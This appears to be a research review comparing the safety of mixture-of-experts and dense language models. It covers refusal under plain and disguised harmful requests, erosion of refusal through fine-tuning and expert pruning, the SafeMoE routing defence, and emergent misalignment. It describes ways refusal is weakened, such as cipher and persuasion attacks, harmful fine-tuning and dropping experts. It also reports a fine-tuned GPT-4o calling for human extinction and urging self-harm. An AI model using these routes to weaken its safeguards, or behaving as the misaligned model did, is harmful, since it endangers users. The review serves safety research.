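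| Chen and colleagues | OpenLlama-3B | LlamaMoE-3B | 3B / about 7B | 3B / 3B | Active parameters, instruction training |

### Plain harmful requests

Yan and colleagues sent each model the 300 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark covering ten categories of harm. GPT-4.1 rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmful rate is the share of replies that scored 3 or more. The last column below gives the difference between the models' harmful rates with a 95% interval, calculated from the published rates as if each came from a separate sample of 300.

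| Dense and MoE models | Harmful rate, dense | Harmful rate, MoE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.81% | 7.40% | 3.4 (−1.2 to 8.0) |
| Mistral-7B and Mixtral 8x7B | 75.77% | 34.58% | 41.2 (34.0 to 48.4) |
| Phi3-4B and Phi-3.5-MoE | 18.35% | 9.70% | 8.7 (3.1 to 14.2) |

Yan and colleagues describe the MoE rates as significantly lower and report relative reductions of 32%, 54% and 47%. But the Qwen difference is about ten requests and could be due to chance. The other two differences are too large to be due to chance, but those pairs are less closely matched. The Phi models come from different releases, 3 and 3.5, so Microsoft may have improved its safety training in between.

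The gap between Mistral-7B and Mixtral is the largest in the literature covered here, but it disappears in another test. *SAFEX* reports that Mistral-7B refused 69.8% of plain harmful requests and Mixtral 70.8%. The two tests agree fairly well on Mixtral, which answered at most 29% of the requests in *SAFEX* and 35% in Yan and colleagues' test. They disagree on Mistral-7B, which answered at most 30% in *SAFEX* but gave harmful answers to 76% in Yan and colleagues' test. The tests used different requests, which may explain part of the disagreement. They may also have used different versions of Mistral-7B, since *SAFEX* tested version 0.1 and Yan and colleagues don't specify theirs. If so, the 41-point gap that Yan and colleagues found reflects one version of Mistral-7B more than it reflects MoE models.

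The other pairs in *SAFEX* are just as close on plain requests. Qwen3-30B-A3B had a refusal rate 1 point higher than the dense Qwen3-32B, and Qwen1.5-MoE had a rate 0.6 points lower than the much larger dense Qwen1.5-32B.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their comparison was not controlled, so they also fine-tuned dense and MoE models on the same data. This second experiment is relevant to how well refusal survives further training.

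### The effect of reasoning

The first Qwen comparison pairs an MoE model with a dense model with about an eighth as many parameters. Yan and colleagues also tested two larger dense Qwen3 models, each with reasoning off and on.

| Model | Harmful rate, reasoning off | Harmful rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | 10.80% | 22.94% |
| Qwen3-8B (dense) | 9.76% | 15.72% |
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 7.63% | 23.12% |
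| Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | 7.41% | 14.10% |

With reasoning off, the harmful rates of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B differ by 0.22 points, or less than one request in 300. The rate falls steadily as the dense models get larger, and the MoE model's rate is about what one would expect from its total parameter count. The MoE model's small advantage over Qwen3-4B may therefore reflect its larger size rather than its division into experts.

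With reasoning turned on, the harmful rate of Qwen3-32B triples and that of the MoE model roughly doubles. The gap between them grows to 9.0 points, with an interval of about 2.8 to 15.2, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But the dense models also differ from one another by nearly as much. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers was 7.4 points lower than Qwen3-32B's and only 1.6 points higher than the MoE model's. Sparse activation can't explain the gap between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, since both are dense, and whatever does explain it might also explain most of the MoE model's advantage. Post-training is one possible cause, since the Qwen team trained Qwen3-8B and the MoE model to imitate larger models. It can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B had the same kind of training and did about as badly as Qwen3-32B.

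It is also unclear whether the judge, GPT-4.1, scored the models' reasoning. Yan and colleagues print one example of a harmful reply with reasoning on, and it shows the model's reasoning, not its final answer. If GPT-4.1 did score the reasoning, a model that thought through a harmful request in detail and then declined could still count as harmful. The gap between Qwen3-32B and the MoE model might then partly reflect differences in how they reason. Barmina and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the reasoning before their judges saw the reply.

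### Do MoE models keep reasoning and refusal apart?

Yan and colleagues propose an explanation for the lower harmful rates. If an MoE model reasons with some experts and refuses with others, it can activate the refusal experts instead of treating a harmful request as a problem to solve. To test this, they took 300 school-level mathematics problems and 300 harmful requests, found the 100 feed-forward neurons most often active for each set, and counted how many were on both lists. In the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 83.3% of the layers had no shared neurons, while every layer of the dense Qwen3-4B had some.

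An MoE layer has far more neurons, however, so two lists of 100 are less likely to overlap even if the model assigns neurons to tasks at random. For two random lists of 100 from a layer with W neurons,

$$\text{expected overlap} = \frac{100 \times 100}{W}, \qquad P(\text{no overlap}) \approx e^{-10{,}000/W}$$

The expert size given earlier for Qwen3-30B-A3B means each expert has 768 neurons. With 128 experts, a layer has 98,304 neurons, so the expected overlap by chance is 0.10 neurons, and the lists should share no neurons in about 90% of layers, or 43 of the 48. Yan and colleagues found no shared neurons in 40. The MoE model's lists therefore overlap no less than random ones would, and if anything slightly more.

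The calculation assumes that each list contains the top 100 neurons of a single layer and that they are equally likely to come from any expert, but the router selects some experts more often than others. If both lists are drawn from 68 experts, which is equivalent to the spread in Fang's results for harmless requests, the chance figure falls to 83%, almost exactly what Yan and colleagues observed.

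The result for the dense model is harder to attribute to chance. A dense model of this size has roughly 10,000 neurons per layer, so two random lists would share one neuron per layer on average, and none in about 37% of layers. The actual lists overlap in every layer, which is well above chance. But the shared neurons might be active on all text, in which case we would learn nothing from them about reasoning or refusal. We could check this with a third list, taken from harmless requests that involve no mathematics.

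The topic confound applies here too, because mathematics problems and harmful requests have almost no subjects in common. Yan and colleagues did not disable any neurons or experts, and they acknowledge that intervention studies are needed. The neuron counts therefore provide little support for this explanation, and the lower harmful rates still need one.

### Disguised requests point in opposite directions

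Fang compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with the dense Qwen3-4B and concluded that the MoE model was more robust. *SAFEX* compared the same MoE model with the dense Qwen3-32B and concluded that MoE models are more fragile.

Fang started with 50 harmful requests that both models refused in plain form. A model that answered 5% of such requests would still have about an 8% chance of refusing all 50, so the two may not have been equally safe to begin with. He then put each request into six fixed templates. The attack success rate was 17.7% for the dense model and 6.9% for the MoE model. At least one template succeeded on every request for the dense model and on 36.7% of requests for the MoE model.

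These totals suggest that the difference may come mostly from one template. Six templates and 50 requests make 300 combinations, and 17.7% of 300 is 53. Every request succeeded at least once, which accounts for 50 of the 53 successes. The simplest explanation is that one template succeeded on all 50 requests and the other five succeeded three times in 250 attempts. Several templates could also have succeeded on almost entirely separate requests, but that would be quite a coincidence. The MoE model's figures have the same pattern, with about 21 successes spread over about 18 requests.

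If one template was responsible, the experiment amounts to a single comparison on 50 requests. The 900 trials Fang reports include three runs with different random seeds at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable next token, so the repeats add almost no information. The keyword judge is also a problem. One of the templates encodes the request, and if a small model couldn't decode it and gave an irrelevant reply, that reply would count as a successful attack.

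In a second test, which reworded each request repeatedly, the disguise succeeded on 22 of 50 requests for the dense model and 10 of 50 for the MoE model. The difference is 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 42. The direction is fairly clear, but the true difference could be small or very large. This test used the same keyword judge, so some successes may not be harmful answers.

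Fang also didn't properly control two other conditions. He ran the MoE model at 4 bits and the dense model at 16. He suggests that the MoE model might do even better at full precision, but he didn't test this, and rounding could affect refusal in either direction. He also doesn't say whether reasoning was on. He capped replies at 512 tokens, so if reasoning was on, some replies might have stopped before the final answer, and the judge would have searched for refusal phrases in unfinished reasoning.

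The next table gives the refusal rates from *SAFEX*, with the last column calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Refusal rate, plain | Refusal rate, disguised | Fall in points | Share of refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 92.6% | 64.8% | 27.8 | 30% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | 93.6% | 45.2% | 48.4 | 52% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B (MoE) | 87.4% | 52.0% | 35.4 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B (MoE) | 85.2% | 52.4% | 32.8 | 38% |
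| Mixtral 8x7B (MoE) | 70.8% | 47.0% | 23.8 | 34% |

The two Qwen3 models refused almost the same share of plain requests, so the 20-point gap on disguised ones is more informative. The gap is also too large to be chance if the test used about 500 requests, which seems likely from the published percentages. Of the comparisons here, this one best supports the view that sparsity weakens refusal.

This is still only one pair, and the MoE models varied enough to warrant caution. Mixtral lost 34% of its refusals, which is closer to the loss for the dense Qwen3-32B than to that for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Something other than sparsity must therefore have a large effect. Post-training is again an obvious candidate because it differed within the Qwen3 pair. *SAFEX* doesn't state the reasoning mode, which changed the harmful rate of Qwen3-32B by 15 points in Yan and colleagues' tests. It also reports only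 refusal rates, so some replies to disguised requests may have been useless rather than harmful.

The two sets of results can both be right. Fang compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen3-4B, which uses about as many parameters per token but has far fewer in total. *SAFEX* compared it with Qwen3-32B, which has about as many in total but uses almost ten times as many per token. If robustness to disguised requests increases with both counts, Qwen3-30B-A3B should do better than Qwen3-4B and worse than Qwen3-32B. Fang suggests that a model with more total parameters could store refusal redundantly across experts. The image classifiers that Puigcerver and colleagues attacked showed a similar pattern. But Fang and *SAFEX* used different requests, disguises and precision, so their results don't establish this ordering.

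### A more recent pair with nearly equal results

Barmina and colleagues ran the same tests, with the same settings and judges, on two models from the newer Qwen3.5 family, the dense 27B and the MoE 35B-A3B. The models have fairly close total parameter counts, but the dense model uses about nine times as many parameters per token.

Barmina and colleagues used two benchmarks. SORRY-Bench contains 440 unsafe instructions in 44 categories, along with 19 altered versions of each, including translations, encodings, changes of style and attempts at persuasion. The researchers left out 37 instructions that appeared in their own training data. XSTest contains 250 harmless questions and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording.

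They ran both benchmarks with no system prompt, with a generic one ("You are a helpful assistant"), and with one that asks for supportive refusals. Each cell lists the dense model's result first.

| Measure, dense / MoE | No system prompt | Generic prompt | Supportive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe instructions answered, original wording | 17.1% / 17.9% | 13.2% / 16.4% | 13.6% / 13.9% |
| Unsafe instructions answered, average of 19 alterations | 25.4% / 26.9% | 25.4% / 26.6% | 19.0% / 17.7% |
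| Unsafe XSTest questions refused | 59.0% / 59.5% | 63.0% / 62.5% | 78.5% / 67.0% |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 13.2% / 13.6% | 12.4% / 14.4% | 24.0% / 27.6% |

Most of the differences are tiny. For the original wording without a system prompt, the 0.8-point difference amounts to about three of the 403 instructions, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 4 points in favour of the MoE model to 6 against it. The test could have missed a small disadvantage for the MoE model, but probably not one as large as the 20-point gap in *SAFEX*. Averaging over all 19 alterations uses much more data, and the gap is at most 1.5 points. The most effective alterations, which try to persuade the model, also worked about equally well on both. The best one succeeded 59.3% of the time with the dense model and 59.6% with the MoE model.

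A simple letter cipher was an exception. The dense model complied with 4.7% of the encoded instructions and the MoE model with 12.9%, or about 19 and 52 of the 403. The difference is about four times its standard error, which is too large to attribute to chance even with 19 alterations tested. The MoE model may have complied more often because it decodes this cipher better, not necessarily because its refusal is weaker. A model has to decode an instruction before it can comply with it, and Barmina and colleagues attribute the dense model's low rates on ciphers to unreliable decoding. Researchers could test this explanation by encoding harmless instructions in the same way and measuring how often each model understood them.

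The supportive prompt also produced a gap on XSTest. With it, the dense model refused 11.5 points more of the unsafe questions than the MoE model did and slightly fewer of the harmless ones, so it separated the two kinds better. Without a system prompt, the models separated them equally well. The gap is weak evidence that the MoE model applies long safety instructions less carefully, because it appeared with only one of the three prompts, and that same prompt helped the MoE model more than the dense one on the altered SORRY-Bench instructions. With only 200 unsafe questions, the XSTest gap could also plausibly be anywhere between 3 and 20 points.

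Finally, Barmina and colleagues fine-tuned both models on supportive refusals in five areas, such as self-harm and weapons, with similar effects. Both models learned to refuse requests similar to the training examples. Out of 22,971 altered instructions across the three prompts, the judge recorded compliance with 9 for the dense model and 25 for the MoE model, and these replies were garbled or only partly translated. But both models became much less likely to refuse other unsafe requests. Without a system prompt, the share of unsafe XSTest questions they refused fell from 59.0% to 17.0% in the dense model and from 59.5% to 19.0% in the MoE model.

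### Early small models and diffusion models

Chen and colleagues came closer than the others to holding safety training constant, because they did the instruction training themselves. They paired pretrained dense and MoE models with similar numbers of active parameters, from about 350 million to 3.5 billion, and trained each model for one pass over the same roughly 50,000 instructions, after removing any related to safety. They then tested the models on four sets of harmful or controversial requests, using three automatic measures of harm. The MoE models were about as safe as the dense ones, and the smallest MoE model had the clearest advantage.

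This result reflects what models do without refusal training more than it reflects refusal itself. Their second experiment is more relevant because they added 500 examples of harmful instructions with refusals to the training data. Harmfulness then fell more in the MoE models than in the dense ones. If the experts were short of safety examples, we would expect it to fall less in the MoE models, especially with only 500 examples. The models were tiny by current standards, and the pretraining data did not match in every pair. For example, LlamaMoE was made by splitting up the dense LLaMA-2-7B and training it further, while its dense counterpart, OpenLlama-3B, is an unrelated model. Still, the result is evidence against a severe shortage of training per expert.

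*MoE-RBench* is also a source for the claim that MoE models are more robust to adversarial attacks than dense models, by about 2 points. That figure is the difference in accuracy on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The test uses examples that people wrote to mislead earlier models, and it doesn't measure refusal.

Chen and colleagues argue that size alone doesn't explain the MoE models' advantage because it was larger on misleading examples than on ordinary ones. In their three main pairs, the MoE model scored 2.1, 2.6 and 2.0 points higher than the dense model on misleading examples, and 1.0, 1.3 and 0.2 points higher on ordinary ones. But the dense models already got about 90% of the ordinary examples right, which left less room to improve. The MoE models made 4%, 5% and 4% fewer errors than the dense models on misleading examples,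 and 10%, 10% and 2% fewer on ordinary ones. By that measure, the advantage was larger on ordinary examples in two of the three pairs, so the evidence that MoE models are especially robust to misleading examples is weak.

Bach and colleagues tested diffusion language models, which start with a reply made entirely of blanks and fill them in over many steps. LLaDA-MoE-7B refused 99% of plain harmful requests, while three dense models refused between 60% and 80%. The MoE model has about as many total parameters as the dense models and uses only about 1 billion per token, so neither count explains its higher refusal rate. Bach and colleagues describe it as the most strongly aligned model they tested, but they didn't match the models' training or investigate why it refused more. The dense models' refusal rates also span 20 points, about the same as the gap between the best of them and the MoE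 model. The result mainly shows that a sparse diffusion model can have a very high refusal rate.

### What remains after allowing for the mismatches

Qwen3-30B-A3B is the only one of these MoE models that has been compared with dense relatives of both relevant sizes. On plain requests with reasoning off, it did about as well as the larger dense model and perhaps slightly better than the smaller one. With reasoning on, it did better than both, although a third dense model nearly matched it. On disguised requests, it did better than the smaller model in one study and worse than the larger one in another. Doing worse than both would most clearly show that sparsity weakens refusal, but this did not happen in any of these tests.

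The MoE models were at least as safe as dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, so these data provide no safety reason to avoid an MoE model when choosing between models that need about the same compute per token. The MoE models also had many more parameters in total, and their developers may have given them better safety training, so any advantage may not come from sparsity.

Among models of about the same total size, *SAFEX* found that MoE models did much worse than dense ones when harmful requests were disguised, while Barmina and colleagues found almost no disadvantage on average. The second comparison has better controls and makes it unlikely that all MoE models share a large disadvantage, though it can't rule one out in particular models. The evidence is also compatible with a difference of a few percentage points in either direction. That would be small compared with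 the effect of turning on reasoning, which raised the harmful rate of the dense Qwen3-32B from 7.63% to 23.12%.

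## Does further training erode refusal faster in MoE models?

There is no good evidence that further training erodes refusal faster in MoE models. Fine-tuning weakens refusal in sparse models, often severely, but it also weakens it in dense models, and the best-matched comparison found almost no difference between the two. An effect specific to MoE models is that the router's scores for harmful requests change as refusal weakens. Keeping those scores close to their original values prevents most of the loss of refusal, although it isn't yet clear that routing is the reason.

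### Why harmless data can weaken refusal

If a model is fine-tuned on summaries of conversations, the loss measures only how well it writes summaries. The loss doesn't penalise answering a harmful request, so the model keeps refusing only if the parameter updates happen not to affect refusal. They may well affect it, because every example shows the model doing what the user asked, and many of the updated parameters also process harmful requests.

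Refusal is also easy to disturb because so much of it depends on the first few words. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies which found that safety training mainly changes the first tokens of a reply. Suppose a model can open its reply either by declining or by starting to answer, and declining scores 2 points higher. Softmax then gives refusal a probability of 88%. If fine-tuning on harmless answers shifts the scores by 3 points in favour of answering, that probability drops to 27%. This example doesn't involve experts or a router, so the same thing can happen in a dense model.

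### How routing changes during fine-tuning

In an MoE model, the router may also stop sending harmful requests to the experts that used to handle them. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, studied this effect and developed a defence called SafeMoE. They measure routing drift on a harmful request x as

$$d(x) = \sum_{i} p_i(x)\,\log\frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x)}$$

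where p_i is the probability that the original model's router gives to expert i at the last token of the request, and q_i is the probability after fine-tuning. The drift is 0 if the probabilities haven't changed.

This formula compares the router's probabilities, not the experts it selects. In the earlier four-expert layer, the scores were 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the router selected the top two experts. If fine-tuning changes the scores of experts 2 and 3 to 0.7 and 0.8, expert 3 replaces expert 2, but the drift is only 0.016. If it instead raises the score of expert 1 to 3.5, the router still selects experts 1 and 2, but the drift is 0.224. High drift therefore doesn't prove that harmful requests now go to different experts.

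Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite separately on two datasets. The harmless dataset contained 5,500 general instructions with answers. The other combined 5,000 conversation summaries with 500 harmful examples, which made up about 9% of the data. During training, they measured the drift on requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of 100 harmful requests. They also calculated a harmfulness score, the percentage of a model's replies that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled unsafe.

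Drift and harmfulness rose together in all three models. Even training on the harmless data increased both, and training on the harmful data increased them much more. The correlation was strong and statistically significant, but any two quantities that grow during training will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. The model's skill at summarising also improves during training, so it would probably correlate with harmfulness too. Successive measurements from one training run also aren't independent, which makes the correlation look more certain than it is.

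### Keeping the routing close to the original

SafeMoE adds a penalty on drift to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \text{average over } x \text{ and } \ell \text{ of } \; D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{s^{(\ell)}_{\text{orig}}(x)}{\tau}\right)\Big\|\;\text{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{s^{(\ell)}(x)}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

Here x runs over 100 harmful requests and ℓ over the layers, s is the list of router scores, and D_KL is the divergence from the drift formula. The temperature τ controls how much the penalty concentrates on the top experts. In the four-expert layer, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the top expert's probability from 61% to 84%.

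Kim and colleagues record the original scores before training. They then fine-tune as usual, but once per epoch (a full pass through the data) they take a few steps that reduce only the penalty. With 5,500 examples in batches of 32, an epoch has about 172 steps, so a three-epoch run is interrupted only three times. The penalty uses the harmful requests without any replies, so these extra steps don't train the model on examples of refusal.

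The table gives their results for two tasks, both with 500 harmful examples in the training data. The task score is word overlap with a reference summary for one task and the percentage of database queries that are exactly right for the other.

| Model and task | Harmfulness, original | Harmfulness, fine-tuned | Harmfulness, SafeMoE | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
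| OLMoE, summaries | 0 | 62 | 5 | 49.3 | 48.9 |
| OLMoE, queries | 0 | 64 | 17 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | 3 | 49 | 0 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, queries | 3 | 37 | 1 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | 0 | 70 | 1 | 52.0 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, queries | 0 | 72 | 4 | 70.1 | 69.1 |

SafeMoE removed most of the added harmfulness and changed task scores by at most 1 point. For OLMoE, it added 17 seconds, or 2.1%, to a training run of about 13 minutes. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned five larger models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, only on 500 harmful examples. Harmfulness rose to between 67 and 84, but with SafeMoE it stayed between 2 and 8.

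The other defences they tried mostly did worse. For example, adding safe examples to the summaries left harmfulness at 46 in OLMoE, 11 in Qwen1.5-MoE and 25 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Kim and colleagues argue that such defences fall short because they were designed for dense models. But they tested only MoE models, so the same defences might do just as badly in dense ones, and we can't tell from their results whether MoE models lose refusal faster.

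The SafeMoE paper also didn't measure over-refusal, though there is some reason to. SafeMoE made Qwen1.5-MoE slightly safer than the original model, and it raised the weight on the top-ranked experts for harmful requests above its original level. If those experts promote refusal, the model might now refuse more harmless requests.

### Is the change in routing the cause?

The SafeMoE experiments are stronger evidence than the correlation, because Kim and colleagues deliberately reduced the drift and harmfulness fell. But the penalty probably restored more than the routing. In their main experiments, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small corrections to selected matrices. They trained corrections only for the attention matrices, so the parameters of the router and experts never changed.

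The routing drifted anyway, because the altered attention layers changed the vectors that reached the router. The penalty could restore the routing only by adjusting attention again, until those vectors produced roughly the original scores. OLMoE's router scores 64 experts in each of 16 layers, so matching all those scores constrains the residual stream quite tightly. Matching them could also restore the refusal direction, and the model might then refuse again even if it didn't matter which experts were active.

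Kim and colleagues also trained all of OLMoE's parameters. Harmfulness rose to 58 without SafeMoE and was 2 with it. They take this as confirmation that routing is central, since the harmful training also updated the experts. However, SafeMoE's penalty could now change any parameter that affects the router's scores, so this experiment doesn't isolate routing either.

A cleaner test would copy the routing from one model to the other without any training. Researchers could record which experts the original model selects for each token of a harmful request, then make the fine-tuned model use those experts up to the first token of its reply. If the fine-tuned model refused again, the changed routing would be a cause of the lost refusals. They could also make the original model use the fine-tuned model's selections. If the original model still refused, and restoring the original routing did not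 make the fine-tuned model refuse, the changed routing would be mostly a side effect.

Keeping the routing intact isn't always enough to preserve refusal, even if routing changes are one cause of its erosion. Zhang and colleagues found that refusal can weaken when the experts change while the routing stays close to the original.

The drift was largest in OLMoE's upper layers, and applying the penalty to the upper half alone worked about as well as applying it everywhere. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because models typically start to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in the middle layers. But upper layers would probably drift more in any case, since their input includes the changed output of every layer below.

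### Freezing the router or the experts

Freezing the router isn't enough to protect refusal in OLMoE, because changes to attention alone can destroy it. Kim and colleagues used LoRA to train only 0.015% of the model's parameters, all in attention, and harmfulness still rose to 62. Training every parameter raised it to 58, which is about the same given that the test has only 100 requests. They didn't train the experts alone or the router alone, so we can't rank the three parts by how vulnerable they are.

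In *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared nine schedules for fine-tuning OLMoE and a DeepSeek MoE model on general instructions. In each half of training, they froze the router, the experts or neither. They report the best safety from training everything in the first half and freezing the router in the second. In OLMoE, average accuracy differed by less than 1 point across the nine schedules, so freezing the router appears to have little effect on accuracy. Freezing might limit direct damage to the router, but changes in the attention layers can still alter its inputs. Liang and colleagues found that routing changes from safety training can also make a model appear safer without repairing its safety-critical experts.

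### Training on mathematics

Yan and colleagues provide the main comparison of dense and MoE models after further training on harmless data. They fine-tuned three models of each kind on MATH401 (arithmetic), MATH500 (harder problems on many topics) and GSM8K (more than 7,400 school-level problems). They used LoRA on attention and feed-forward layers, then ran the HEx-PHI test on each model. The table gives the change in the harmful rate in percentage points, with the dense model first. The last row is calculated from the others.

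| Dense / MoE model | MATH401 | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen1.5-MoE | 12.17 / −4.06 | 10.45 / −0.94 | 8.70 / 1.34 |
| Phi3-4B / Phi-3.5-MoE | 1.46 / 0.00 | −0.55 / 0.97 | 5.75 / 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B / Mixtral 8x7B | −2.61 / 3.98 | 2.49 / 4.80 | 11.28 / 14.18 |
| Average | 3.67 / −0.03 | 4.13 / 1.61 | 8.58 / 5.40 |
| Average without the Qwen models | −0.58 / 1.99 | 0.97 / 2.89 | 8.52 / 7.43 |

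On average, the harmful rate rose less in the MoE models on all three datasets, and Yan and colleagues conclude that MoE models are less vulnerable. But this result depends on the Qwen models, which are a poor match because Qwen3-4B is a reasoning model and Qwen1.5-MoE is an older, non-reasoning model. Yan and colleagues used Qwen1.5-MoE instead of Qwen3-30B-A3B because of limited computing resources. Without the Qwen models, the harmful rate rose more in the MoE models on two of the datasets and slightly less on the third, GSM8K.

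Reasoning might explain much of the increase in Qwen3-4B's harmful rate. If the rate started at 10.8%, the model's rate with reasoning off, training raised it to between 19.5% and 23%, close to the 22.9% the model had with reasoning on before fine-tuning. Training may therefore have made the model reason more about harmful requests, which couldn't happen in the same way in a model without a reasoning mode.

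Mixtral did worse than Mistral-7B on all three datasets, but Mistral-7B had fewer safe replies to lose. Before fine-tuning, 76% of its test replies were already harmful, compared with 35% of Mixtral's. Training on GSM8K removed 47% of Mistral-7B's safe replies and 22% of Mixtral's. Training on MATH500 removed 10% and 7%. By this measure, Mixtral did better on two of the three datasets.

Most of the changes are also too small to interpret. With 300 requests, a change must exceed roughly 5 to 8 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance, if the tests before and after training are treated as separate samples. Only five of the 18 changes are that large: all three for Qwen3-4B, and the GSM8K results for Mistral-7B and Mixtral. Using the same requests both times makes the test more sensitive, but Yan and colleagues don't report how many individual replies changed. The averages describe these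 six models and don't show that sparsity protects refusal. The MoE models differ more among themselves than the averages do. On GSM8K, the harmful rate rose by 14 points in Mixtral and by less than 1 in Phi-3.5-MoE.

The Qwen3.5 models that Barmina and colleagues fine-tuned are a better match, since they belong to the same generation and received the same new training. Refusal of unsafe XSTest questions fell by just over 40 points in both models. This is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that MoE and dense models lose refusal at about the same rate, though it comes from only one pair of models and training on supportive refusals is unusual.

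### Running or keeping fewer experts

Developers can also weaken refusal without any training when they make a model cheaper to run, commonly by using fewer experts per token than in training. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested this on nine MoE models with 472 harmful requests, each given both plainly and in a form that discourages refusal. The table gives attack success rates for the seven models in their main test, with about two thirds to three quarters of the active experts kept.

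| Model | Experts per token, before / after | Rescales the weights | Change on plain requests, in points | Disguised requests, before | Disguised requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 / 3 | no | 0.0 | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| OLMoE | 8 / 6 | no | −0.6 | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 / 4 | no | +3.4 | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 / 4 | yes | +0.8 | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 / 3 | yes | −0.6 | 6.6% | 6.0% |
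| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 / 6 | yes | 0.0 | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| Moonlight-16B | 6 / 4 | yes | −4.9 | 86.9% | 81.6% |

On disguised requests, three models became clearly less safe and two became safer. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 1.8 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the changes in safety. Human raters confirmed the effect in Qwen1.5-MoE but found a smaller increase in clearly harmful replies, 13.6 points. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they found an increase of only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

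The three affected models don't rescale the remaining experts' weights to add up to 1. In the four-expert layer without rescaling, the selected experts have weights of 0.609 and 0.224. Dropping the second lowers their total weight by 27%, so the experts contribute less to the residual stream. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested the effect of this smaller contribution by keeping every expert and only reducing the weights, and the attack success rate rose in all three models. When they removed experts but restored the total weight, it rose only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the experts' smaller total contribution therefore seems to matter more than the absence of particular experts.

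Most of the damage happened at the start of the reply. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 replies that changed from safe to harmful differed from the original at the first token. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues propose a remedy called SafeStart, which uses all the usual experts for the request and the first eight tokens of the reply, and fewer after that. SafeStart reduced the change in attack success rate to between −0.6 and +1.3 points in the three affected models and kept at least 85% of the speed gain for small and medium batches.

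Compression can also weaken refusal in dense models, which have no experts to drop but can be compressed in other ways, such as by removing whole layers. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) found that removing layers from small language models lowered their refusal rates on unsafe requests from 66–97% to 29–51%. Retraining a compressed Qwen model on data that included safety examples restored its original behaviour of refusing 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining without safety examples left it refusing 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

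There is less evidence on permanently removing or merging experts. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* tested several compression methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Fairness and safety results were least stable when experts were merged. They were generally more stable when parameters were stored at lower precision, though this was not harmless. The effects of removing or merging experts depended heavily on how much safety data the researchers used.

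Safety benchmarks often measure something other than refusal. In *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026), the benchmarks for safety, bias and ethics cover gender bias, truthfulness and moral judgement. In one of the paper's tests, randomly removing experts to compress a model by 25% raised its moral judgement score from 52.9 to 55.5, but that score doesn't measure whether the smaller model still refuses harmful requests.

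## Does sparsity keep narrow harmful training from spreading?

There is no good evidence that sparsity keeps narrow harmful training from spreading. One study of three sparse models found less spread at higher sparsity, and a test of a fourth found almost no spread, but dense models often show just as little. Some very large sparse models became clearly misaligned after the same kind of training. The effects of training length and optimiser choice are better documented than the effect of whether the model is sparse.

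### Misaligned but still refusing

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. In some of them, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, it called for the end of the human race, recommended violence to people who wanted money fast or encouraged users to electrocute themselves. When the effects of narrow harmful training spread like this, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

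*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code alone doesn't cause it. The model seems to generalise from the intent that the examples imply.

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the original eight questions 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. A low rate in another model should be judged against the full range of 6% to 20%, not only against 20%.

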